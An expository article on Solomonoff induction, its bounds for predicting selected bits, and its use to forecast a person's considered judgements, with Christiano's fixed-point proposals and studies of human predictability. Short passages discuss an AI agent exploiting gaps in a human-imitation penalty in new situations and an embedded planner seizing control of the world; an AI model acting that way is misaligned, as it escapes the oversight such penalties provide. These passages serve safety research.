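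The regret bound also doesn't guarantee that M will predict the easy bits of a sequence well. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A simple rival predictor gives each odd bit a probability of 1/2 and then predicts its repetition with certainty. On n pairs this rival loses n bits, all on the odd positions, so M loses at most n bits plus a constant in total. If M finds some regularity in the odd bits and loses only n − 50 bits there, the bound allows it to lose 50 bits plus the constant on the even positions, where a child would make no mistakes. This problem does not arise if the odd bits are fair coin tosses, because the whole sequence then has a simple computable source and Solomonoff's theorem applies. It remains when no computable source explains the odd bits.

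Hutter asked in 2004 whether M would nevertheless learn to predict the repeated bits. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that normalised M does. The theorem covers any computable rule that, given the sequence so far, either names the next bit or abstains. If the rule names infinitely many bits and is always right about them, then the probability normalised M gives to those bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

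The proof concerns programs that print the sequence correctly up to some point and then print a bit that breaks the rule. Because the rule is computable, a machine can monitor every program's output and cut it off at the first violation, so each of these programs becomes one that prints a finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly the first n bits and stop contribute a share of the total weight M gives those bits that tends to zero as n grows. Changing the last bit of a finite string changes its weight among such stopping programs by at most a constant factor, so the weight on the wrong bit also tends to zero relative to the weight on the right one.

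The claim that the share vanishes came from four other mathematicians, whose proof Lattimore and colleagues cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version and found none, but their own method proves the claim. It shows that if one raises the share at each n to any fixed power above 1, the results have a finite sum, so the share must go to zero.

The theorem requires the rule's program to finish at every step along the actual sequence, even when the rule makes no prediction. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result fails for rules that run for ever instead of abstaining. They also left open what happens when the rule gives only probabilities, as it would for a person who sometimes answers the same question differently. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

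### Why normalising matters here

Unlike most results about M, this one depends on whether M is normalised. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of repeated bits on which the probability that unnormalised M assigns to the repeated bit does not tend to 1.

The cause is the missing probability. For any small number, there is a string after which M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than that number. To build one, we approximate M from below, and whenever the estimate for one possible next bit passes a chosen threshold, we append the other bit. Each extension excludes a fixed amount of M's probability, so the process must end. At that point both continuations have little probability, but the string itself still has a fair amount, because the construction is a short program that prints it. Joining such strings gives an infinite sequence on which almost all of the next bit's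 probability is missing again and again. If we write every bit twice, a fixed share is missing again and again just before a repeated bit.

On this sequence, unnormalised M's probability for the right bit stays above some positive constant, and M does not favour the wrong bit. Normalising restores convergence, which is another reason to use normalised M when forecasting answers.

### Errors that fade but have no finite sum

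On a computable sequence, the errors shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the sum can be infinite when only some of the bits follow a rule. On some sequences of repeated bits, normalised M's errors on the repetitions go to zero, yet their sum grows without limit. Even with the simplest possible rule for answering questions, which is to always answer 0, the errors on the answers add up to infinity for some infinite list of questions.

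Their proof uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice places weights on strings, with a total of at most 1. Each weight stands for programs that print the string and then break the rule, and M must give those programs at least a fixed fraction of that weight. Bob has one unit of probability, representing M's, which he sends down the tree of strings. The error at a string is Alice's weight there divided by the probability Bob has sent through it, and Bob tries to keep the sum of the errors along every path at most 1. He could always do this if Alice announced all her weights at the start. The difficulty is that both players move in stages and neither may take anything back, just as an approximation to M from below can only rise.

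Alice first places 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00, and waits. Bob must send at least half of his probability through 0 to keep the sum of the errors within 1. If he sends more than half, Alice places 1/2 on the string 1. Bob has less than half left to send there, so the error exceeds 1. If he sends exactly half, all of it must continue to 00. Alice then places 1/2 on the string 01. Bob can send at most his other half there, so the errors on that path add up to at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4. Alice can make the sum as large as she likes by nesting versions of this strategy inside one another.

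The divergence is slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum can never grow faster than a power of log N, where N is the number of steps, whereas errors of 1/2 at regular intervals would make it grow in proportion to N. They also show that if each error is raised to a fixed power γ greater than 1, such as 2, the sum is always finite. The table gives the bounds for a rule with a k-bit program, leaving out constant factors.

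| Predictor and rule | Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised M, any computable pattern | Sum of errors up to step N | k² 2^k (log N)² (log log N)² |
| Normalised M, any computable pattern | Sum of errors to the power γ > 1 | k^(2γ) 2^(γk) |
| Normalised M, yes-or-no rule with a limit on running time | Sum of errors to the power γ > 1 | k^(1+γ) (log k)^(2γ) |

With a 1,000-bit program and γ = 2, the second bound is around 10^614, which is too large to show much more than that the sum is finite. The third bound applies to classifiers, which take a question of any length and return one bit, provided that the program finishes within some computable time limit fixed in advance. This bound is polynomial in the program's length instead of exponential. For the same program length and γ, it is roughly 10^13, multiplied by an unknown constant that depends on the time limit. That is much smaller,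 but still too large to be useful for a few thousand answers. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound also holds for patterns in general.

The better bound comes from an old idea in machine learning, the halving algorithm, which predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with fewer than 2^k rules the algorithm makes fewer than k mistakes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov similarly group the possible rules by following the majority at each answer, which gives k groups rather than 2^k separate rules. This works because the rules all make their predictions at the same places, after the questions, whereas patterns in general can differ over which bits they predict.

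Whether the infinite sum matters depends on what M is used for. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with sunrises. Each even-numbered bit is 0 if the sun rises that day, and the odd-numbered bits carry extra information from a black box. Without the box, M becomes confident that the sun will go on rising for ever. With certain outputs from the box, M's probability of a sunrise tomorrow still tends to 1, but the product of these daily probabilities over the whole future is zero, so M in effect gives zero probability to the sun rising every day, even if it does.

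No program can produce such a black-box sequence, and under every computable measure these sequences together have probability zero. So ordinary questions seem unlikely ever to cause this behaviour. The result counts against the stronger claim that M's total error on the answers stays finite for all possible questions.

### Taking the questions as given

We can keep the stronger claim if we stop predicting the questions. In an appendix, Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider online semimeasures, which assign probabilities only to the answers and treat each question as an input. The hypotheses are then programs that read the questions so far and return the next answer, or probabilities for it. As before, mixing all the lower semicomputable online semimeasures gives a predictor that dominates each of them.

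The same three-line derivation applies, but now all the loss falls on the answers. This predictor doesn't forecast the questions, so it can't offset losses on the answers by predicting the questions well, as M could. If a k-bit program gives the answers, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant for every sequence of questions, including uncomputable ones. For a 1,000-bit program, k ln 2 is again about 693. The bound requires no time limit or normalising.

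This version also covers noisy answers. Chernov and colleagues had already observed that Solomonoff's bound for random sources holds unchanged if every hypothesis takes the inputs as given. A person whose answers follow computable probabilities that depend on the question would therefore fall under the bound of 347 for a 1,000-bit source, even if no computable process generated the questions. The theorem about normalised M left this case open.

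This approach works only if it is clear from the start which bits are inputs and which are forecasts. That is easy with a survey, and also for AIXI, which uses this kind of predictor with its own actions as the inputs. It is harder if the bits of interest overlap or depend on what happened earlier. Bauwens and Kuznetsov mention the case of someone who wants consistent probabilities for many possible catastrophes at once, where the data determine what counts as a catastrophe. That person has to predict everything with a single M, so the weaker results for selected bits apply.

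## Using the ideal predictor to answer as a person would

Nobody has a correct theory of how people reach their judgements, but M doesn't need one. A psychologist who wants to forecast someone's answers has to pick a model first, perhaps one based on habit or on what the person's friends think, whereas M mixes over all computable models. The regret bound therefore compares M with every computable model of the person, including those no psychologist has thought of. If the predictor takes the questions as given, the bound applies only to its predictions of the answers.

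M doesn't need a theory of the person's values either. It is hard to work out what someone wants, and from that what they would judge, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and mistakes. A man who eats cake every night may like cake, or he may want to lose weight and lack willpower. We may not be able to tell which from his behaviour alone. A forecast of his answer is easier to check, because we can ask him.

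The idealisation also lets us define a prediction without saying how to compute it. We can define "what she would say after a weekend's thought" as M's forecast, given a specified universal machine and body of data. We can then ask whether this definition picks out the right answer separately from whether any machine can approximate the forecast.

The definition is clearest when the forecast concerns something that might really happen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a way to arrange this in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Before each decision, a machine flips a biased coin with, say, a 0.001 per cent chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, the machine asks the person. Either way, the machine acts on a forecast of what the person would say if the coin landed heads. In a million decisions, the person would answer about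 ten times. As long as the predictor cannot foresee the coin flips, these real answers are a fair sample of the ones it has to forecast.

### Short models and long ones

Models of a person range from short and crude to long and detailed. Suppose a 1,000-bit model loses an average of 0.5 bits per yes-or-no answer, like a forecaster who is always 89 per cent confident and is right 89 per cent of the time. A 1,000,000-bit model loses only 0.1 bits, which corresponds to confidence and accuracy of nearly 99 per cent. At eight bits per character, the shorter model is about the length of a sentence and the longer one about 20,000 words.

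By the regret bound, M's total loss after n answers is at most 1,000 + 0.5n bits because of the short model, and at most 1,000,000 + 0.1n bits because of the long one. The two bounds are equal when 0.4n = 999,000, or after about 2.5 million answers.

| Answers so far | Bound per answer from the short model | Bound per answer from the long model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.60 bits | 100.1 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.51 bits | 10.1 bits |
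| 1,000,000 | 0.50 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 2,500,000 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 25,000,000 | 0.50 bits | 0.14 bits |

Both bounds hold at once, so the lower one is the effective guarantee. Someone who answered 100 questions a day would need 68 years to reach the crossover. On a record of realistic length, the useful guarantee therefore comes from the crude short model, and the existence of an excellent long model guarantees almost nothing. A model of medium length can help. For example, a 50,000-bit model that loses 0.2 bits per answer would give the lowest bound of the three between about 163,000 and 9.5 million answers.

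### Paying in advance with other data

Data about the rest of the world can remove most of the penalty for a long model's length before the first question. If a hypothesis ν has weight w(y) after M reads background material y, M's regret relative to ν from then on is at most −log₂ w(y), by the same dominance argument as before. If the material raises the long model's weight from 2^−1,000,000 to 2^−20,000, this bound falls to 20,000 bits. If the short model's bound is still 1,000 bits, the crossover comes after 47,500 answers, or about 16 months at 100 a day.

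A library would plausibly help this much, because a detailed model of a person consists largely of facts about other things. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) divides one explanation of a record of human actions into an account of how Earth works and a specification of where on Earth the data come from. Books on physics, biology and history would supply much of the first part, and the person's letters would supply much of the second.

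Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist essentially of that description, and we will have learned nothing about the person alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to extract a self-contained model of the person from M's best hypothesis, but it matters less to someone who only wants the answers.

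The background y can also go on an extra input tape of the universal machine, instead of in front of the data. A hypothesis ν then has weight 2^−K(ν|y), where K(ν|y) is the length of the shortest program for ν given y. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes that K(ν|y) is never more than K(ν), so extra knowledge cannot make the bound worse. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* considers the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, though the better choice in practice may depend on the kind of knowledge. A textbook on memory seems to suit the extra tape, since there is no need to predict its sentences, while a diary fits well in front of the answers because the same person wrote both.

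Background information about a person also reduces the need for their direct answers. Someone who says "please be careful with those boxes" will probably object to any plan that involves dropping them, and Christiano notes that a sophisticated predictor could infer this without any examples of dropped boxes. A weak predictor might have to ask the person regularly.

### Questions on a new subject

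However much data M has, it must stay somewhat unsure about questions of a new kind. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a version of this for a Bayesian predictor of human actions. For any hypothesis about a person who has never faced a question about organ donation, there is a second program that agrees with it until the first such question and predicts yes to everything afterwards. If the change takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Both make the same forecasts until organ donation comes up, so a billion answers on other subjects leave that ratio unchanged.

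A millionth of the original weight is too little to harm a forecast, but a change that took only five bits would keep 1/32 of that weight, or about 3 per cent. Simple changes in behaviour keep the most weight, especially when a simple event triggers them. As the record grows, simple events that have not yet happened run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

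Their concern is an AI system that maximises a reward under a penalty for departing from predicted human behaviour. Such a system could wait for a new situation and then do something that no human would do but that the predictor has not ruled out. The consequence is milder for someone who only reads the forecasts. M's total loss stays within its bound, but its first forecasts on a new subject deserve less confidence than those it makes after seeing many examples. This matters for moral questions that the person has never considered, which are often the ones people want to ask.

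### Considered judgement as a fixed point

A person's quick answer to a hard question may not be worth much, even if M could forecast it perfectly. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tries to define a better answer that a good predictor could still predict.

Suppose someone has a few days to answer a question Q. They may use a computer, talk to friends and run experiments. They may also put any other question to a black box J, which replies at once. Let R[J] be the function that takes each question Q to the final answer the person would give with J's help. Christiano holds everything else fixed, as if the same few days began again each time with a different question on the computer.

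R[J] should be at least as good as J, because the person can consult J and copy its reply. If J = R[J], then J already gives the answers that the person would reach by thinking further with its help, and Christiano then says that J reflects the person's considered judgement.

Chess shows how this could make someone far more capable. Asked whether White can force a win from some position, the person asks J about each position that White could reach in one move, and answers yes if J calls any of them a win for White. They do the same for Black's moves, and they recognise checkmate when they see it. If J is right about all positions one move from the end, the person will be right about those two moves from the end, and so on back to the opening. A person who can do no more than follow the rules would then play perfectly. (They would need to treat repeated positions with care, because a chess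 game can go round in a loop.)

A fixed point always exists if J may give its answers at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose that on question A the person copies J's answer to question B, and on B they say the opposite of J's answer to A. No definite pair of answers is consistent, but J is consistent if it answers yes to each question with probability 1/2. In general, Christiano limits every question and answer to a gigabyte, so a randomised J is a finite list of probabilities. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then applies, which states that any continuous rule that maps the set of such lists into itself leaves at least one list unchanged.

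The theorem doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is unique. If the person answers question A by copying J's answer to question B, and answers B by copying J's answer to A, then "yes to both" and "no to both" are equally consistent, and neither involves any thought about the questions.

### Getting the predictor to find it

To find such a J, Christiano assumes a function Predict that takes a list of past observations and returns a sample of what comes next. The list is a log L of questions, each followed by the person's answer. J(Q) is Predict(L + Q), the predicted next entry after Q.

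Whenever someone asks a question Q₀, there is a 99 per cent chance that the procedure makes one call to Predict and returns the result. In the other 1 per cent of cases it also trains the predictor:

1. It computes J(Q₀).
2. It generates a random question Q.
3. The person spends a few days answering Q, consulting J as they like. Their answer is R[J](Q).
4. It adds Q and the answer to the log.

The person consults the same predictor whose log they are extending. Each consultation takes one call to Predict, which avoids an infinite regress of people consulting simulated people. If Predict is perfect, J(Q) is what the log would contain after Q, which is R[J](Q), so J = R[J].

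Christiano also assumes that Predict can make reasonable forecasts about itself, since it has to forecast what the person will do after reading its replies. None of the bounds above guarantees this for M, because they require a computable model of the person, and there may be no such model of a person who consults M.

### Why random questions fail

This first version is flawed even if Predict is very good, because a random file is almost certainly gibberish. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, so a particular short question might never come up in the lifetime of the universe. A predictor can do very well on the log and still be wrong about every meaningful question, because such questions contribute almost nothing to its total loss.

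Another problem is that J(Q) predicts what the person would say if Q had come up at random. Someone whose 100,000 coin flips spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect a trick, and it is hard to predict how they would answer.

Christiano's second version trains the predictor on the kinds of question that people really ask it. Each log entry now begins with a marker. After a 0 come a question and the person's answer. After a 1 comes a question that someone put to J, without an answer. J(Q) becomes Predict(L + 0 + Q), and the training steps change as follows:

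1. The procedure computes J(Q₀), as before.
2. It samples a question Q from Predict(L + 1), which forecasts what someone might ask J.
3. The person answers Q with J's help.
4. The procedure picks at random one of the questions that J answered in steps 1 and 3. Call it Q*. With probability 1/2 it logs 0, Q and the person's answer, and otherwise it logs 1 and Q*.

Suppose the training question is whether a city should close a road to cars. While working on it, the person asks J how many people drive along the road and what the shopkeepers think. One of these questions may go into the log after a 1, and the predictor will then generate others like it for later training. If its forecasts are good, the training questions have the same distribution as the questions J has to answer, including those asked only to help answer another question.

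The second version still takes a lot of the person's time. Ten thousand questions would lead to about 100 training sessions of three days each, so the person would work for about 300 days, and about half of their answers would never enter the log.

A fixed 1 per cent also applies regardless of how hard the person's answer is to predict. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a predictor that may ask the person when its leading hypotheses disagree. It gives each possible answer with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If one of two leading hypotheses gives yes a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the predictor answers yes with probability 0.6, answers no with probability 0.1, and asks the person with probability 0.3.

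They tested this on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, using 531,441 hypotheses about the agent. In each of 20 runs of 32,768 steps, a client needed a restaurant on about 12,300 steps. The predictor asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run. They also prove that the chance of asking goes to zero, and that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge, its probability stays limited when the predictor takes over.

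These guarantees hold only if the person's true policy is among the hypotheses and the cut-off for "leading" is well below that policy's starting weight. The starting weight was about two in a million in the example, but it would be 2^−1,000,000 for a million-bit model of a real person. A predictor with a cut-off below that would have to count a vast number of hypotheses as leading.

### Limiting the depth

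A variant from February 2015 avoids fixed points by giving every question a depth. The person, here a philosopher, works for a month on a question of depth D and may send sub-questions to the predictor, which answers them as the philosopher would at depth D − 1. At depth 0 the philosopher works without help. Answers at depth 0 depend only on the philosopher, answers at depth 1 depend on the philosopher and the answers at depth 0, and so on, so only one set of answers is possible. With ten sub-questions per question, an answer at depth 3 draws on 1,111 months of thought, or about 93 years.

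For training, the philosopher works on the original question half the time. Otherwise they take a sub-question that the predictor samples from its forecast of past sessions, so about a quarter of the sessions are one level down and an eighth are two levels down. In every session they must work on the question they are given, even if they know that someone really wants the answer to the original one. They must also complete the session after the procedure has given its final answer, whatever that answer was, or the predictor would have no real session to forecast.

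With a depth limit of 3, the chess method can look only a few moves ahead, and reasoning that needs more steps must be compressed to fit. A depth limit is still safer when questions refer back to one another, because each question in a chain has a lower depth than the one before it, so the chain cannot form a loop.

The 2015 variant returns the most likely answer, while Christiano's Predict returns a random sample from the forecast. Sampling is safer for long answers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher falls ill and writes nothing, and a 99 per cent chance that they write one of a billion equally likely essays. The most likely answer is then a blank page, because each essay has a probability of about one in a billion. A random sample would be an essay 99 per cent of the time. However, sampling also reproduces the person's occasional lapses, so about 11 of 1,110 sub-questions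 would come back blank. For a yes-or-no question, it is better to report the probability, because a "yes" could mean a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

### Whether the judgement deserves trust

Christiano imagines a four-year-old using the same procedure. The child's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, and a much wiser being might say the same about adults. Christiano replies that adults know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" and have time to use the answers. They could play perfect chess this way, while the child would still play badly. There may therefore be a threshold above which a person can use the procedure to reach almost any answer, and most adults may be above it.

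The chess example supports this only in part. Checkmate is easy to recognise, so the chain of sub-questions ends in answers that are certainly right. Moral questions have no obvious equivalent of checkmate, and a long chain of them might only elaborate the views the person started with. Christiano falls back on the claim that the result would probably still be much wiser than we are. The objection also does not apply to someone who wants to know what a person would conclude, without assuming that the conclusion is correct.

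A person's answer does not always improve with more time to think. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal precisely by describing how to work out what is good, but did not consider the result an adequate solution. His later essay on Arbital, *Approval directed agents*, describes the reflection in that proposal as outlandish. Someone who thinks for a very long time inside a thought experiment might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they live in a simulation. Christiano prefers to ask what the person would say after a few hours at their desk, which is also much easier to predict.

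### Bad fixed points

A consistent set of answers can also be terrible. Christiano imagines a text V so persuasive or disorienting that anyone who reads it answers their own question with V. If J replies V to everything, the person reads V and also answers V, so J = R[J].

An extreme case like this seems unlikely, since people can answer some questions without consulting anything. Milder versions are more plausible, especially when the person searches through many options. Suppose they look for the best plan themselves, then ask J for the best plan and adopt J's if it looks better. Any excellent plan that turns up even occasionally will become the fixed point, but so will a plan that only looks excellent.

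Christiano proposes checking everything in great detail, for example by asking J whether reading a given answer might lead to a mistake. This works if the checks remove errors faster than they introduce them, as in a computer built from unreliable parts. Christiano expects careful people to meet this condition but offers no proof, and the checks rely on the same J that may be at fault. If the condition fails, Christiano recommends sets of questions that cannot form loops, which the depth limit provides. A depth limit rules out self-supporting answers, but a persuasive mistake at depth 0 can still spread to higher depths.

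### Predictors that cannot simulate a brain

M can predict someone by running a model of every cell in their body. A real machine would not have enough computing power for this, so it would need shortcuts. When the person is making a plan, one shortcut is to guess their aim, work out a good plan for it and predict that they will choose that plan. If the machine plans well but has the aim slightly wrong, its forecasts will be right whenever the same plan suits both aims. When the aims require different plans, it will forecast a skilful plan for the wrong aim, and the error will not have shown up in its earlier forecasts.

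One reply is that a predictor needs no special faculty for planning, just as it needs none for weather to forecast rain. A learned model far cruder than a brain can predict a good deal of what people do. This reply is convincing for answers that take a minute, but less so for someone who spends two weeks on a mathematical problem and breaks it into parts. A predictor without the resources to simulate that person must also choose which parts are worth working on, which is very like planning, possibly by methods that nobody understands. Christiano's procedure, which allows a few days per question, is closer to the two-week case.

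*Approval directed agents* addresses the same worry. It proposes a machine that takes whichever action a person would rate most highly, instead of pursuing a goal. But the machine might run a calculation because it helps forecast those ratings, and it would then be pursuing a goal again. Christiano suggests choosing these internal steps by predicted approval too, down to a level where the machine simply follows its program. He thinks the most important question to follow up is probably whether this is realistic.

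Some critics argue that a planner inside the predictor would try to seize control of the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter trace this argument to a 2008 text by Yudkowsky and reject it. They argue that the planner's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of. A model of the world in which those choices affect nothing else fits everything that has happened and is simpler than one in which they do, so the planner has no reason to consider actions outside the computation. A related argument is that any machine able to simulate human planning must contain a dangerous planner. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is fairly lazy, and that computing a plan to send certain emails does not send them.

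These replies address the risk of catastrophe but not the problem of accuracy. A predictor that isn't trying to influence the world can still be wrong about what someone is aiming at. Christiano proposes a more direct test of accuracy, in which we record the circumstances of some decisions, let the person deliberate about them at length, and see whether the machine's prediction or the person's own quick judgement is closer to the result. The test should allow as much time for deliberation as the intended use does, because a machine that predicts one-minute answers well may use methods that fail to predict the result of two weeks of deliberation.

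## Checking how predictable human judgements are

Only experiments can show how good a computable model of a person can be, because the regret bound doesn't specify this. Some experiments test whether people judge sequences roughly as M does, by how short a description each sequence has. M could predict people even if they don't judge this way, but a simple rule behind their judgements would give it a short model to start from. Researchers have also tested predictability more directly, by building general predictors of people's answers and measuring how well these predictors perform.

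### Do people favour short descriptions?

Asked which is likelier to come from a fair coin, HHHHHHHH or HTHTTHTT, most people choose the second, although each has a probability of 1/256. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, argue that people are in effect answering a different question, which is how strongly the sequence points to a coin instead of some regular process:

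randomness(x) = log₂ P(x | coin) − log₂ P(x | regular).

If the regular process is a universal machine fed with random bits, this comes to about K(x) − n, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and n is the number of tosses. A sequence then looks random if no program much shorter than the sequence prints it.

A short program prints the binary digits of π, but hardly anyone would notice a pattern in them, so a universal machine can't be quite the right model of human judgements. Griffiths and colleagues therefore replaced it with weaker machines that can only repeat short patterns, copy a stretch of the sequence or mirror it. They asked 40 students to sort 128 sequences of eight tosses into those from a fair coin and those from some other process. When students saw each whole sequence at once, predictions from the best of these machines had a correlation of 0.83 with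 their judgements, compared with 0.38 for an estimate of algorithmic complexity based on small Turing machines. When the tosses appeared one at a time, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.45, and the students no longer seemed to notice mirror symmetry.

The weak machines had an advantage because the researchers tuned several of their parameters to the data. For eight-bit strings, the choice of universal machine can also change almost any ranking, so the result is evidence against small Turing machines as a model of people more than against M in general.

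*A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people remember a sequence made from two tones by storing it as a short formula in a mental language. The language has instructions to stay on the same tone, change to the other one, and repeat any instruction or group of instructions. Participants heard a sequence several times and then tried to catch occasional wrong tones. For ten sequences of 16 tones, the length of the shortest formula correlated at 0.98 with a combined score for slowness and errors. On the hardest sequence, participants caught only 41 per cent of the wrong tones. The correlation was 0.63 for sequences of 12 tones. For sequences of six tones, the effect disappeared once the researchers excluded AAAAAA, probably because people can remember six tones without compressing them.

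However, people don't always find the shortest formula. The shortest formula for ABBAAB divides it into AB, BA and AB, which splits both double tones. Longer formulas that keep such runs together matched participants' performance better. With this restriction, formula length predicted performance better than six measures from other researchers, including an estimate of algorithmic complexity. Participants also picked up how often one tone followed another, which takes only counting, as in Laplace's rule. Planton and colleagues chose the longer sequences themselves, which could have favoured their theory, but it also predicted performance better than the other measures for sequences of six and eight tones, where they tested every suitable sequence.

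These findings are relevant to the choice of universal machine, because the case against rigged machines rested partly on our sense of what is natural, and experiments like these measure a small part of that sense. But we can't use a language for describing tones to work out which moral views are simple.

### Trying to be random

People are predictable even when they try not to be. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe this as the basic consensus of the field. A common mistake is to switch between heads and tails too often. In an experiment that Griffiths and colleagues reanalysed, 97 people rated sequences of 21 tosses and judged those with about 14 switches most random. A fair coin produces about ten. If someone's own "random" sequences switched 70 per cent of the time, a predictor that knew only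 this would lose an average of 0.88 bits per toss instead of 1, saving 119 bits over a thousand tosses.

Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*, tested 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 online. The participants made up 12 coin tosses and ten rolls of a die, guessed ten cards, pointed ten times at one of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid. The estimated algorithmic complexity of their responses peaked at around age 25, declined slowly until 60 and then fell faster. The curve describes averages and compares different people at different ages, so some of the decline could reflect differences between generations. A person's score on one task also only weakly predicted their score on another, and scores on the grid were almost unrelated to the rest. A predictor could use someone's age, but would still need to learn that person's habits.

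### The retest ceiling

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, to 1,052 American adults and repeated them two weeks later. The two sets of answers agreed 79.5 per cent of the time. Expecting 100 per cent accuracy from a predictor would therefore be unfair, so researchers often divide its accuracy by the retest agreement. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85 per cent figure in the original version of this study was such a ratio, not a raw rate of agreement.

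The ratio can make a predictor look better than it is. Someone who guessed the most common answer to each question, without knowing anything else about the participants, would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is 75 per cent of the retest figure. A stricter score measures how much of the gap between this baseline and the retest figure the predictor closes. The table gives both scores for the results in the study's 2026 revision.

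| Forecast based on | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest agreement | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, after training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

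Retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling on prediction accuracy either. Suppose someone answers a question yes with probability 0.9, independently each time. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a predictor that always forecasts yes is right 90 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no questions with an average agreement of 79.5 per cent, the best possible accuracy lies between 79.5 and 88.4 per cent. It is 79.5 per cent if 59 per cent of the questions get perfectly stable answers and the rest get yes or no with equal probability, and 88.4 per cent if every question is equally noisy.

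This calculation treats the two answers as independent, but they may not be. People may repeat their first answer because they remember it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If they change their minds during the two weeks, the calculation counts the change as noise, even if a good predictor could have foreseen both answers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a forecast was. The natural score for M is regret, which is its log loss minus the loss of a predictor that used the person's own answer probabilities. In the equally noisy case, that predictor would still lose 0.52 bits per answer, so one that lost 0.60 bits would have a regret of 0.08 bits. But two answers per question are far too few to estimate the probabilities for each question.

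### Predicting particular people

In the study by Park and colleagues, an AI voice interviewer asked each participant about their life and views, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The researchers gave each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and asked it to answer questions as that person would. They withheld the answer to each target question and removed questions that largely repeated the interview. Even so, the transcripts stated the answers to about one in ten questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

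Removing a random 80 per cent of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so the remaining text, about 1,300 words, supplied roughly three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic details. This fits the suggestion that letters and diaries could replace many direct answers in M's data.

Richer material about a person also made the model's forecasts more specific to that person. With only demographic details, its answers matched the person's own 61 per cent of the time, and matched the answers it gave when no particular person was specified 75 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey, its answers matched the person's 73 per cent of the time and the generic answers 64 per cent of the time.

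The method failed on games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error with the interview and survey was 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own retest error was 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. Anyone predicting a person's judgements therefore has to decide whether to predict the values the person expresses or how the person acts.

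*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another data set, Twin-2K-500, which holds more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that language models given these records predict withheld answers with 71.7 per cent accuracy, or 87.7 per cent of the retest figure, but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers checked. The 87.7 per cent is hard to judge without the score for guessing common answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of answers to personality questionnaires and found that many models stayed close to the population average or to their own defaults, so a low average error did not prove that they had captured the individual.

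### Predicting choices in experiments

Centaur is the best-known attempt at a general predictor of human choices. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Like M, Centaur forecasts each choice from everything that came before it in the session, including the participant's earlier choices.

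Centaur's log loss was 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.84 for Llama without the extra training and 0.81 for specialised psychological models. Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. Its log loss was 0.74 bits against Llama's 0.91 on a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, and 2.38 against 2.77 on logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

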